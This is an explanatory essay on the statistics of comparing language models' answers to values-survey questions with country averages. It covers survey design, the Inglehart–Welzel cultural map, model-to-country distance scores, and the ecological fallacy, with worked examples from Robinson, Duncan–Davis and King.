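# Aggregation and ecological inference errors in measuring whose values a language model reflects

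## How a language model is compared with a country

Researchers who want to know whose values a language model reflects often give it questions from an international values survey and compare its answers with those of people in different countries. For example, interviewers ask how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always). Suppose a model answers 8 and the closest country average is 7.9. The researcher then reports that the model resembles that country. With a hundred or more questions, the same procedure produces a ranking of countries from most to least similar to the model.

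The 8 is the model's answer to one particular prompt, while the 7.9 is the average answer of a thousand or more people, some of whom may have answered 1 and some 10. What their closeness means depends on how the researcher obtained the 8 and how the survey organisation obtained the 7.9.

### The surveys

Much of the human data in this research comes from the World Values Survey, which the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981 and which has since covered more than 120 societies. It grew out of the European Values Study, with which it still shares a core of common questions. The European Social Survey is a separate programme that has gone into the field about every two years since 2002. It includes a 21-question scale of basic values by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The World Values Survey, the European Values Study's *EVS 2017* and the European Social Survey's *Frequently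 Asked Questions* set out similar rules for sampling and translation:

| | World Values Survey | European Values Study | European Social Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents sampled | 18 and over | 18 and over | 15 and over |
| Target sample per country | 1,200 (1,000 in small countries, 1,500 in very large and diverse ones) | 1,200 (1,000 in small countries) | 1,500 (800 in small countries) |
| Translation required for languages spoken by | 15% of the population | 5% of the population | 5% of the population, as a first language |
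| Latest completed wave | 2017–2022 | 2017–2021 | 2023–24 |

"Small" means fewer than two million people. Each target is an effective sample size, the number of purely random interviews that would give the same precision, so the real number of interviews is usually higher.

Newer survey waves are under way. According to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*, that survey's eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to end in 2026. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* (2025) describes a wave that some countries will join only in 2027. In *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026) expected 31 countries to take part in the 2025–26 round and planned data releases in November 2026 and April 2027. Almost every country in that round interviews half its sample face to face and has the other half fill in the questionnaire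 themselves. Early returns suggest that self-completion over-represents better-educated people in many countries, which could shift a country's average even if nobody's views have changed.

The European Values Study and the World Values Survey pooled their data for 2017 to 2022. The *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, published by GESIS, the German social science archive that keeps the European files, holds 156,658 respondents from 92 countries and territories. Fieldwork dates varied widely between countries. The American interviews took place in April and May 2017 and the Indian ones in June and early July 2023. The American interviews were only in English and the Indian ones only in Hindi. The World Values Survey defines its target population without regard to language, but a resident who doesn't speak the interview language can hardly take part. Germany, Russia and eight other countries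 ran both surveys, so a researcher can find two averages for each.

The Integrated Values Surveys combine the long-run files of both programmes. They contain 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories since 1981, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*. Studies that place a model on the cultural map of the world, a chart with one point per country, use this merged file.

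The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks more about politics and current affairs. Its latest global survey ran from February 8 to May 13, 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026). ThePrint's *Trump's global ratings fall* (2026) reports a sample of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, an average of about 1,170 per country.

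The three academic surveys all release files with one row of answers per respondent. The European Social Survey's files are free for non-commercial use. Anyone can use this data to see how much people in a country disagree, or to compare a model with Egyptian graduates or Chilean pensioners. Benchmarks for language models often leave out this detail. GlobalOpinionQA, which Esin Durmus and colleagues built in 2023 from World Values Survey and Pew questions, stores only the percentage of each country's respondents that chose each option. These percentages can show that a country is split on divorce, but not which people accept it or whether those people also trust their neighbours.

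### From questionnaire to ranking

Researchers first choose which survey questions to use. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models with 66 countries. They took the English questionnaire of the World Values Survey's seventh wave, dropped the questions that require personal experience or have an objective answer, and kept 144. Papadopoulou, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *Large Language Models as Mirrors of Societal Moral Standards*, used only the 19 moral questions, including one on divorce. The selection can change the result, since a model may be close to one country on divorce and to another on trust in government. The weighting can also change it. Liu and colleagues count every question equally, so topics with more questions affect the final score more. Jian, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Representational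 Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation*, average within each topic first and then across topics.

Next the researcher writes a prompt. Liu and colleagues ask the model for a percentage for every answer option and show it five examples of the format. Papadopoulou and colleagues use statements such as "In China, getting a divorce is always justifiable" and measure the probability the model assigns to the closing words. Survey organisations fix their wording once and train interviewers to keep to it, but people who test models have no such convention. Their prompts differ in language, the order of the options and the instructions around the question. Researchers dispute whether these differences matter more than differences between countries.

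The model's output must then be converted to a number. If the model writes "8", that number can be used directly. Papadopoulou and colleagues instead use the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next tokens (words or parts of words). They compare two opposed judgments, such as "ethical" and "unethical", after the same opening, by subtracting one log probability from the other. They then average the difference over five pairs of words. This gives a score for each country and topic, but the score is not in the units of the survey's scale, and it depends partly on how common the chosen words are in ordinary text.

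The simplest way to summarize a country's answers is to average them, but the result depends on how non-response is coded. Papadopoulou and colleagues replaced "don't know" and missing answers with zero, on a scale that starts at 1, to keep non-response from affecting the averages. If those zeros enter the mean, as their description implies, they lower it. For example, if a tenth of respondents give no answer about divorce and the others average 6, the country scores 5.4 and looks stricter than the people who answered. In the Pew data, the same researchers coded "morally acceptable" as 1 and a refusal to answer as −1. They acknowledge that averaging can hide minority views, but chose it as the most practical method.

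Liu and colleagues keep more of the human data. For each country, they compute the answer distribution, which is the share of respondents who chose each option. Their formula counts every respondent equally, without the design weights that survey teams calculate to correct for people's unequal chances of selection.

Once the model's answers and the country's are both expressed as numbers, the researcher measures how far apart they are. To compare a single answer with an average, the researcher subtracts one from the other. Comparing two distributions requires a formula that combines several differences into one figure, and researchers use more than one such formula. Liu and colleagues report an alignment score between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the model's distribution and the country's are identical.

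Papadopoulou and colleagues compute a correlation instead, a number between −1 and 1 that measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they do so perfectly, 0 if they show no such pattern, and −1 if one rises as the other falls. A correlation ignores the overall level of the scores, so a model that rated divorce exactly two points too high in every country would still have a correlation of 1. The small, early models in this study mostly had correlations far below 1, and those for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, were close to zero.

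The last step is to rank the countries by score, but a ranking doesn't show how large the gaps between them are. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, Liu and colleagues found the highest scores with the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and the lowest with Myanmar (0.788) and Egypt (0.786). All 66 countries fall within about 0.11 of each other on a scale of length 1, and the top two differ by only about 0.002.

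Interpreting a high similarity score also requires a baseline. Liu and colleagues averaged the answer distributions of all the countries and checked how close each country was to this world average. Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia were among the countries closest to DeepSeek-R1, but the world average was even closer to each of them. They may rank high in large part because their opinions are fairly typical, in which case their rank is weak evidence that the model has absorbed anything particularly Chilean or Mongolian.

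### A respondent, a population or a prediction

It is still unclear what the model's answer represents. One possibility is to treat the model as a single survey respondent, so that its answer of 8 is one person's opinion. But comparing one person's opinion with a country average is a poor way to find out where that person comes from, because many people hold views far from the average of their own country.

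A researcher can also treat the model as a whole population. The researcher asks the divorce question a hundred times with some randomness switched on, gets perhaps seventy 8s and thirty 7s, and treats these as shares of an imaginary public. Token probabilities give a similar result without the repetition. Jian and colleagues label the options A, B, C and so on, request the probabilities of the twenty most likely first tokens, keep those that are valid letters and rescale them to add up to 100%. Researchers can then compare the spread of the model's answers with the spread of answers within a country. This assumes that a model's uncertainty about its next word corresponds to disagreement among people, but the way the numbers are produced doesn't guarantee that.

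The model's answer can also be a prediction about a named population. If a model is asked how Egyptians feel about divorce, its answer can be checked against the survey. Jian and colleagues prompted models with descriptions of 2,420 groups in 59 countries, defined by country and by characteristics such as age, sex, education and income, and they call the resulting score accuracy. They found that models simulate people in richer and more technologically advanced countries more accurately. This finding concerns what models know, or at least can reproduce. Just as a pollster can forecast the vote for a party without supporting it, a model can predict Egyptians' answers well without giving those answers as its own.

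Liu and colleagues ask the model to state percentages because Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto found in 2025 that models express distributions better this way than through token probabilities or repeated answers. But when the prompt names no country, it is unclear whose percentages the model is giving. They could be a guess about humanity at large or about the people who usually answer surveys, or they could correspond to no population at all.

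Which reading is reasonable depends largely on the prompt. A default answer, given when the prompt names no country or person to speak for, is suited to measuring whose views users meet when they don't ask for anyone's in particular. A country prompt tells the model to answer as a person from a named country, or to predict what such a person would answer, and so tests whether the model can represent that country when told to. The two kinds of prompt can produce different scores. In Liu and colleagues' results, GPT-5's alignment score with China rose from 0.835 by default to 0.895 when the prompt told the model to pretend to be Chinese. With the equivalent instruction for Germany, its score rose from 0.883 to 0.913, while the score for Aya-23, an older multilingual model, fell slightly, from 0.818 to 0.808. A report that "GPT-5 aligns with China at 0.9" would be accurate for the country prompt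 but misleading about the model's default answers.

### Averages and spread

A country's average does not show how much people's answers vary. If half the people in one country answer 1 to the divorce question and half answer 10, the average is 5.5. The average is also 5.5 in a second country where half answer 5 and half answer 6. A model that answers 6 is equally close to both countries' averages, even though half the people in the second country give that answer and nobody in the first does.

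Within-country variance measures the spread inside a country by averaging each person's squared distance from the country's average. It is 20.25 for the first country and 0.25 for the second. Its square root, the standard deviation, gives the spread in points on the scale, which is 4.5 for the first country and 0.5 for the second.

Countries also differ from one another, and their averages have a variance too. The between-country share, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, compares the two:

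between-country share = variance between country averages ÷ (variance between country averages + typical variance within countries)

The share of variation that lies between countries would be 1 if everyone within each country agreed and only countries differed, and 0 if every country had the same average. Suppose that for divorce the variance between country averages is 2 and the typical variance within countries is 8. The share is then 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, and the other 80% of the variation is among people in the same country. The standard deviation within a country would be about 2.8 points, so a person who answers 8 where the average is 5.5 would not be unusual. A model that answers 8 could therefore resemble many people in that country even though the ranking places it closer to another one.

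Researchers disagree about whether to compare a model with country averages. Some consider these averages a sound yardstick. Others would compare models with individual people, partly because inferring something about individuals from a pattern among countries is a known error, the ecological fallacy. A third view is that answers from different countries, and from models, are not on the same scale, so the difference between an 8 and a 7.9 has no clear meaning. The disagreement depends on four factual questions: how much values differ between countries compared with within them, whether a different distance score would change which country is closest to the model, whether a model that matches a country's average also matches the individuals who live there, and whether the wording and language of a prompt change a model's answers by more than the differences between countries.

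## The case for using country averages

Researchers who defend country averages want to measure societies, and they do not regard a society's culture as a summary of its members' personalities. Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*, distinguish two research traditions that often use the same kind of data. Cross-cultural psychologists study how culture shapes individual minds. Comparative culturologists, the paper's term for the second group, study how whole societies differ, a tradition that began with the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede. To them, a country's average answer on divorce is a fact about the country, much like a fertility rate of 1.6 children per woman, which is useful even though it describes no individual woman.

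In *On “Nationology”*, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is collective by definition, so studying it through individual differences contradicts the concept. They compare a national culture to a gravitational field in which individuals orbit the nation's central tendency at different distances, and subcultures move within the same limited orbit. In World Values Survey data, they found that people's values form concentric circles around their nation's centre. Averaging locates that centre by cancelling out individual variation, an effect they call the "miracle of aggregation".

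### Why a small between-country share allows a precise average

The argument resembles a thought experiment that Bliese, Maltarich and Hendricks credit to the psychologist Larry James in *Back to Basics with Mixed-Effects Models* (2017). An experimenter randomly assigns people to rooms of different temperatures and asks them to estimate the temperature. Each estimate is an imperfect measurement of a property of the room. The average of many estimates will be close to the true temperature, even if one person's estimate is far off.

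How close it comes depends on the number of people and on the between-country share, r. Set the total variance of people's answers to 1. The true country averages then have a variance of r, and people within a country have a variance of 1 − r. A survey of n randomly chosen people gives the country's true average plus a sampling error, and that error has a variance of (1 − r) ÷ n. The reliability of a country average is the part of the variance in measured averages that comes from true differences between countries:

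reliability = r ÷ (r + (1 − r) ÷ n) = (n × r) ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Statisticians call r the ICC(1) and this reliability the ICC(2). Bliese uses the latter term in *Intraclass Correlation Coefficient 2 or ICC(2) from an aov model*, which is part of the documentation of a statistics package.

Suppose only a tenth of the variation in answers lies between countries, so r is 0.10. A single respondent then has a reliability of 0.10 as a measure of the country. By the formula, reliability rises to 0.53 with ten respondents, 0.92 with a hundred, and about 0.99 (100 ÷ 100.9) with 1,000. Bliese and colleagues report that in workplace data, the between-group share is often below 0.05 for measures such as well-being. Even a share of 0.05 would give a reliability of 0.98 with 1,000 respondents.

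Country averages can be precise even when most variation lies within countries. In the divorce example, answers within a country have a standard deviation of 2.8 points, but the average of 1,000 respondents typically misses the country's true average by only 0.09 points.

The formula covers only errors that vary from person to person. If a poor translation makes everyone in a country sound half a point more tolerant, the average will be half a point too high however many people the survey reaches. Measuring the averages more precisely also doesn't make the differences between countries larger relative to the differences among people. *Normative modernization, social integration, and collective wellbeing* (2026), a cross-national study of wellbeing, treats a low between-country share of the variation as a main limitation even where the country averages are fairly reliable.

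Room temperature also differs from opinion because it has a true value, so a person who guesses ten degrees too high has made a mistake. If the average answer in a country is 7, a person there who considers divorce never justifiable has not made a mistake, and that answer is noise only to someone trying to measure something other than people's opinions.

In *Rethinking the Concept and Measurement of Societal Culture in Light of Empirical Findings* (2014), Schwartz, the psychologist behind the European Social Survey's value scale, accepted the evidence that people within a country often disagree about values and dropped the assumption that a culture consists of values its members share. He instead defined culture as a system of norms outside the individual that underlies how a society's institutions work. Competitive schools and labour markets, for example, put pressure on everyone to value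 success, including people who resent it. The effects of temperament and personal experience differ from person to person and largely cancel out in a big sample, while the effect of institutions remains in the average because it is in the same direction for everyone.

A country's average can be informative even when its people disagree. This argument is most convincing when answers are spread around a single peak. If half a country answers 1 on a question about divorce and the other half answers 10, it is hard to see what norm the average of 5.5 would measure.

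### Do nations differ more than the people in them?

Inglehart and Welzel (2010) write in *Changing Mass Priorities* that "cross-national differences dwarf the differences within given societies." They report that the share of people who say God is very important in their lives ranges from 3% in the most secular countries to 98% in the most traditional. On their cultural map, an oval representing the average standard deviation within countries covers a small part of the area. They also find that the gap in average values between university-educated Americans and university-educated Germans is 2.5 times the gap between university-educated Americans and other Americans. The gap between American men and German men is 12 times the gap between American men and American women.

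These comparisons show that nationality predicts values better than education or sex does. But they compare group averages, so they leave out most of the disagreement among individuals. For example, nationality could account for 20% of the variation among people and education for 5%, with the remaining 75% unrelated to either. Even if the oval extends a full standard deviation to each side of a country's point, it would contain only about four in ten of that country's people, assuming their scores roughly follow a bell curve.

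Akaliyski and colleagues' evidence has a similar limit. They report that nations account for most of the variation in values once they average individuals by town or region, and that ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings add very little. The reliability formula shows how much of this result averaging alone could produce. Suppose that nationality accounts for 10% of the variation among people (r = 0.10), that each town has 50 respondents, and that towns in the same country differ only by chance. Nationality would then account for 85% of the variation among town averages. The finding supports comparing nations rather than regions, because it implies that towns in the same country are alike on average, but it doesn't imply that people within a town agree.

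The claim that values differ much more between countries than within them also fails in some settings. In *Within and Between-Country Value Diversity in Europe*, Magun, Rudnev and Schmidt cite earlier work by Magun and Rudnev using Schwartz's value scale, which found that the averages of European countries differ by much less than two within-country standard deviations, so their populations overlap heavily. This does not necessarily defeat the case for country averages, since an average can be precise even where populations overlap.

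A better argument for treating the averages as properties of countries is that they are stable and correlate with other national characteristics. Inglehart and Welzel found that countries' scores on the two dimensions of their map correlated at 0.95 and 0.92 from one survey wave to the next. Average life satisfaction in 97 countries correlated at 0.94 with the results of the Gallup World Poll, a separate programme that uses a slightly different scale. Scores on one of the dimensions, self-expression values, correlated on average at 0.77 with ten measures of economic development and at 0.79 with ten measures of political and social development, such as government effectiveness. Random error could not produce this pattern, but a bias that recurs in the same country in every wave could produce some of the stability.

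Most of these arguments come from a close-knit group. Welzel co-wrote three of the four papers that make this case, all except Schwartz's. He is also vice-president of the association that runs the World Values Survey, according to the survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023).

### How the cultural map is built

The Inglehart–Welzel cultural map turns the answers to ten survey questions into one point per country. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and mainly reflects the importance of religion. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual choice and tolerance.

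Each axis rests mainly on five questions. *World Value Survey Data*, a guide to the survey's variables, lists them with their correlations across 65 societies in the 1990s:

| Axis | Question | Correlation with the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional to secular-rational | Importance of God in one's life | 0.91 |
| | Qualities children should learn (autonomy index) | 0.88 |
| | Whether abortion is justifiable | 0.78 |
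| | National pride | 0.78 |
| | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | 0.72 |
| Survival to self-expression | Priorities for the country (postmaterialism index) | 0.86 |
| | Happiness | 0.81 |
| | Whether homosexuality is justifiable | 0.78 |
| | Having signed a petition | 0.77 |
| | Trust in other people | 0.56 |

The table leaves out the direction of each correlation. Belief in God's importance goes with traditional values, for example, and happiness with self-expression values.

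Two of the ten are small indices. For the autonomy index, respondents choose up to five important qualities for children from a list. Obedience and religious faith count towards the traditional end of the index, and independence and determination count towards the secular end. For the postmaterialism index, respondents pick the two most important of four national goals. Order and stable prices count as materialist, while free speech and a greater say in government count as postmaterialist. The score is 1 for two materialist choices, 2 for a mixture and 3 for two postmaterialist choices.

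Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, rebuilt the map from 393,536 interviews conducted between 2005 and 2022. They first standardised each question by subtracting the overall mean from every answer and dividing the result by the standard deviation. Otherwise, a question with ten answer options could outweigh one with three.

They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that captures the most variation, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. These two sums serve as axes, which varimax rotation turns so that each question, as far as possible, counts heavily on one and lightly on the other.

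Tao and colleagues rescaled each respondent's two scores as the World Values Survey's instructions prescribe. They multiplied the self-expression score by 1.81 and added 0.38, and multiplied the secular-rational score by 1.61 and subtracted 0.01. They then averaged the scores of all respondents in each country and survey year, and averaged those yearly figures for each country. Egypt, Kuwait, Qatar, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan dropped out because at least one of the ten questions had no valid answers there. That left 107 countries and territories.

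In this analysis of individual respondents, the two axes captured 39% of the variation in the ten answers. Inglehart and Welzel report that the same two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variation between countries. The ten answers seem to correlate more strongly across countries than across individuals. For example, two people who both consider God important may disagree about abortion, but countries where many people consider God important usually also have many who reject abortion.

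Minkov and colleagues do not see this as a defect. They understand a cultural dimension as a set of associated variables that researchers group together to explain differences between societies. It need not reflect a single psychological trait, so comparative culturologists and psychologists cannot use the same tests of validity. If the ten questions barely correlate within Italy, a psychologist would doubt that they measure one trait in Italians, but a culturologist claims only that they correlate across countries.

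### Language models among the countries

Tao and colleagues placed a model on the map by giving it the same ten questions. They told the model that it was "an average human being" responding to a survey, and in nine variants replaced this phrase with others such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. The researchers standardised the model's answers with the human means and standard deviations, applied the weights from the human data and rescaled the result in the same way. The model's point is the average over the ten wordings, and its alignment score is the straight-line distance to a country's point, where a smaller distance means closer alignment.

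The final version of the study covers five models that OpenAI released between May 2020 and May 2024. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The newest, GPT-4o, was a distance of 0.20 from Finland and 0.21 from Andorra, but 4.10 from Jordan and 4.00 from Libya.

Tao and colleagues then added a country prompt, which told the model that it was an average human being born and living in a particular country:

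| Model | Average distance, default answer | Average distance, country prompt | Countries that the prompt brought closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

The percentage of countries for which the prompt helped would be misleading on its own. It was higher for GPT-3 than for GPT-4o, but the average improvement was about three times as large for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's distance from the Jordanian average fell from 4.10 to 0.36 with the prompt. Its distance from the Finnish average rose from 0.20 to 2.43 when it was told to answer as a Finn, so its default closeness to Finland is poor evidence of knowledge about Finland.

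The researchers found no systematic effect of wording, but their ten prompts were all in English and differed only in how they described the respondent. The map also loses information, because a model that is stricter on abortion than a country but less religious can still have the same position on the map if the two differences cancel out.

The map uses a small set of questions, and another selection might give a different result. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) used far more of the World Values Survey. It compared one of OpenAI's GPT models with 94,278 people from 65 nations on 262 variables, sampling 1,000 answers per question from the model to imitate the size of a national survey. A cluster analysis, which groups the most similar sets of answers, put the model closest to the United States and Uruguay. Canada, Britain, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands were among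 the next closest, and Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest.

For their main test, Atari and colleagues calculated how strongly the model's answers correlated with each nation's average answers across all the variables. They then compared this similarity with an existing measure of each nation's cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, so the model's answers tended to be less similar to those of nations culturally farther from the United States. This figure covers 49 nations because the other 16 had no distance score. The paper's abstract links the figure to cognitive tasks, but in the results it comes from the survey questions.

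The correlation of −0.70 means that cultural distance from the United States accounts for about half (0.49) of the variation between nations in their similarity to the model. Similarity correlated even more strongly, at 0.85, with both national income per person and the United Nations' Human Development Index. Rich countries tend to be culturally closer to the United States, so these correlations alone do not separate cultural closeness from wealth and development as explanations.

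Atari and colleagues also gave the model a task that does not ask for opinions, in which it chose the two most closely related items out of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People who think in abstract categories tend to pair hair with beard, while those who attend more to relationships pair hair with shampoo. The model's average was closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. This result makes it less likely that the Western profile is an accident of the survey's questions. However, on two of the other components of the survey data, the model was an outlier from every human population, including Western ones.

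### What a match with a country means

If country averages are a sound basis for comparison, a researcher can say which country's average answers a model's answers resemble. For example, a researcher could say that GPT-4o's default answers to ten questions in English put it closer to Finland's average position than to Jordan's. This helps someone who wants to know in which countries a chatbot's answers would fit the prevailing norms and in which they would seem foreign. It doesn't mean that a randomly chosen Finn would agree with GPT-4o, or that every Jordanian would disagree.

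The claim also covers only survey answers. Inglehart and Welzel can defend human averages by pointing to their links with democracy and economic development, but no such links have been established for a model's position on the map. Tao and colleagues note that people's answers to values surveys have been linked to real behaviour, but caution against assuming that a model's answers predict what it does in ordinary conversations.

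Defenders of country averages do not claim to describe individuals. Inglehart and Welzel write that individual Italians can fall anywhere on the map. Some critics had said that averaging attitudes commits the ecological fallacy. The two reply that the sociologist William Robinson, whose 1950 article is the classic source on the fallacy, showed only that a relationship between two variables among groups need not hold among individuals. This rules out assuming that a finding at one level holds at the other, but it does not rule out calculating averages, which economists routinely do with income.

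Hofstede made the same distinction, stating that applying national scores to individuals commits the ecological fallacy. *What national culture dimension scores for individuals tell us about people*, a study of 44,000 people in 54 countries, presents this rule as a serious limitation, since "people communicate, not countries". The study therefore calculated a separate score on two of the cultural dimensions for each person in the data.

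## The case for comparing models with people instead of countries

A country's average values do not describe the individual people who use a language model. Critics of country averages therefore want researchers to compare models with individual survey respondents, or at least with groups such as graduates and pensioners, before concluding whose values a model reflects. Their main argument is that country comparisons risk the ecological fallacy, the error of drawing conclusions about individuals from group data, which sociologists have known about since 1950.

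### Robinson's census correlations

In the first half of the twentieth century, sociologists often had figures for areas but not for the people who lived there. To study individuals, they correlated one percentage with another across cities, counties or states. Robinson, in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), tested this practice on the 1930 US census, which also let him calculate the correlations for individuals.

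Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of those born in the United States. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was therefore positive, at 0.118. Robinson then took the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents in each state, and correlated those. The result was −0.526, so states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. He also did the calculation for the nine large regions that the census calls divisions, and repeated the whole exercise for race:

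| Correlation with illiteracy | Individuals | 48 states | 9 divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being foreign-born | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |
| Being Black | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |

Someone with only the state figures might commit the ecological fallacy and wrongly conclude that immigrants were more literate than people born in the country. For race, the state figures have the right sign but greatly exaggerate the strength of the relationship.

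The sign reversed because of where immigrants lived. They were less literate than their neighbours, but most had settled in the North and West, where people born in the United States were usually literate, and few had moved to the South, where illiteracy was high.

Voting data can show the same reversal. Kuriwaki and McCartan (2026), in *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, give the example of George Wallace, a segregationist who ran for president in 1968. In North Carolina, Wallace did best in counties with many Black residents. But in a survey of the former Confederate states, only 0.3% of Black respondents who had voted said they had chosen him. His support in those North Carolina counties came from white voters, who backed him more strongly where more of their neighbours were Black. In neighbouring South Carolina, the county pattern was the opposite, with Wallace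 getting fewer votes in counties with more Black residents.

Robinson also worked out how the correlations are related. Rearranged and applied to countries, his equation is:

r = √(Sx × Sy) × B + √((1 − Sx) × (1 − Sy)) × W

Here r is the correlation between two variables among all individuals, B is the correlation between the country averages, and W is the average correlation within countries. Sx and Sy are the shares of each variable's variance that lie between countries.

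If both shares are 10%, the equation becomes r = 0.1 × B + 0.9 × W. A correlation of 0.8 between country averages then adds only 0.08 to the correlation among individuals, and a correlation of −0.1 within countries is enough to make the total slightly negative. In Robinson's data, the equation implies that foreign birth and illiteracy had a correlation above 0.118 within the average state, because the correlation within states had to outweigh the negative one between them.

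Studies of language models report many correlations across countries. Atari and colleagues, for example, found that a GPT model's similarity to a nation correlated at 0.85 with the nation's income per person. This correlation is very weak evidence that the model resembles rich Egyptians more than poor ones, although that may be true. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the model's answers with those of rich and poor Egyptians.

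### How a country's mix of people changes its average

Country averages can differ even when similar people in each country think alike. Suppose that in countries A and B, 70% of graduates and 40% of other people agree with a statement. Half the people in A are graduates, but only a tenth of those in B are:

| | Graduates who agree | Others who agree | Graduates in the population | Country average |
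|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 70% | 40% | 50% | 55% |
| Country B | 70% | 40% | 10% | 43% |
| Country C | 82% | 52% | 10% | 55% |

If a model agrees with the statement, it is 45 points from A's average and 57 points from B's, so a ranking places it closer to A. But a graduate in A is as likely to agree with the model as a graduate in B, and the same is true of non-graduates. The 12-point gap is a composition effect, equal to the difference between the countries' shares of graduates (40 percentage points) multiplied by the difference in agreement between graduates and non-graduates (30 points).

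Composition can also hide a real difference. Country C has the same average as A, so the model is equally close to both. But graduates and non-graduates in C are each 12 points more likely to agree than their counterparts in A, and the averages match only because C has a smaller share of graduates.

A researcher can correct for this by reweighting. If graduates made up half of B's population and each group kept its views, B's average would be 55%, the same as A's. The calculation requires separate figures for graduates and others. Reweighting also helps when a survey sample has a different mix from the country's population. If graduates in A were more willing to answer the survey and made up 60% of the sample, the survey average would be 58% instead of 55%.

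Whether to reweight depends on the purpose of the comparison. The unadjusted average is the right measure of how often a randomly chosen resident would agree with the model, because B really does have fewer people who agree. To learn whether living in A rather than B changes people's views, a researcher should compare people with the same education.

Education is unlikely to explain every difference between countries. Inglehart and Welzel found a larger gap between American and German graduates than between American graduates and other Americans. A European study discussed later directly tests the effect of population composition. But a ranking of countries by their averages cannot show whether countries differ because their populations have different compositions or because similar people in them hold different views.

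### What totals reveal about groups

Suppose a researcher knows only that 30% of a country's people are graduates and 50% agree with a statement. The share of graduates who agree could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the half that agrees and the half that disagrees are each large enough to include every graduate.

The sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis published a general method for finding such limits in 1953, which Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross‐Level/Ecological Inference*, explain. If g is the share of graduates and a is the share of the population that agrees, then the share of graduates who agree lies between these limits:

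lowest possible share = (a − (1 − g)) ÷ g, or 0 if that is negative

highest possible share = a ÷ g, or 1 if that is more than 1

If 90% of the country agrees, the limits are much tighter. Non-graduates make up only 70% of the population, so even if they all agree, the other 20 points must come from graduates. Graduates make up 30% of the population, so at least 67% of them agree.

Duncan and Davis used the example of women employed in Chicago in 1940. Of 409,853 employed women, 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were not white. Even if every non-white woman was a domestic worker, the other 6,073 domestic workers must have been white. The totals imply that between 1.6% and 8.8% of employed white women worked in domestic service, which is a fairly narrow range. For employed non-white women, the range is 0 to 100%.

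The limits are least helpful for small groups and divisive questions. If a group makes up 10% of the population and between 10% and 90% of the country agrees with a statement, then, judging from the total alone, anywhere from none to all of the group could agree. National agreement falls within that range on many of the moral questions that researchers put to language models.

Totals for smaller areas can narrow the range of possible answers. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, combined the limits from 250 precincts in Philadelphia and found that between 0.1% and 43.7% of Hispanic residents of voting age had voted. An older way of calculating the limits gave a range of 0 to 100%.

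A researcher has to add an assumption to get a single estimate instead of a range. Ecological regression, which the statistician Leo Goodman described in 1953, assumes that members of a group behave the same way on average wherever they live. Cho and Manski use an invented example of two precincts to show how much the estimate depends on the assumption. Under Goodman's assumption, 19% of Black voters in both precincts chose the Democrat. If the researcher instead assumes that voters of every race within a precinct chose the Democrat at the same rate, the same totals imply that 60% of Black voters in one precinct and 51% in the other chose the Democrat.

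The regression can even produce impossible results. King describes a 1994 court case about Ohio election districts in which an expert witness used the regression to estimate that 109.63% of Black voters in one district had voted for the Democrat. Of the 23 estimates the witness reported, 13 were above 100%.

King's method combines regression with the Duncan–Davis limits. In the country with 30% graduates and 50% agreement, the two unknown shares must satisfy this equation:

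0.3 × share of graduates who agree + 0.7 × share of others who agree = 0.5

Many pairs of shares do so, such as 100% and 29%, 50% and 50%, or 0% and 71%. These pairs form a line on a graph. King draws one such line for every area and uses all the areas together to estimate where the pairs usually lie. He then favours the part of each area's line closest to the centre of that pattern. The estimates always stay between 0% and 100%.

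King assumes that the pairs cluster around a single peak, in a bell-shaped distribution cut off at 0 and 100%, and that areas are independent of one another once their mix of groups is taken into account. He also assumes that a group's average behaviour does not depend on how large the group is in its area. He argues that the estimates are often accurate even when this last assumption fails, and offers extensions for cases where it does. But Cho and Manski report that the method's estimates and margins of error are unreliable when its assumptions fail, and that in simulations it usually gave almost the same results as ordinary regression.

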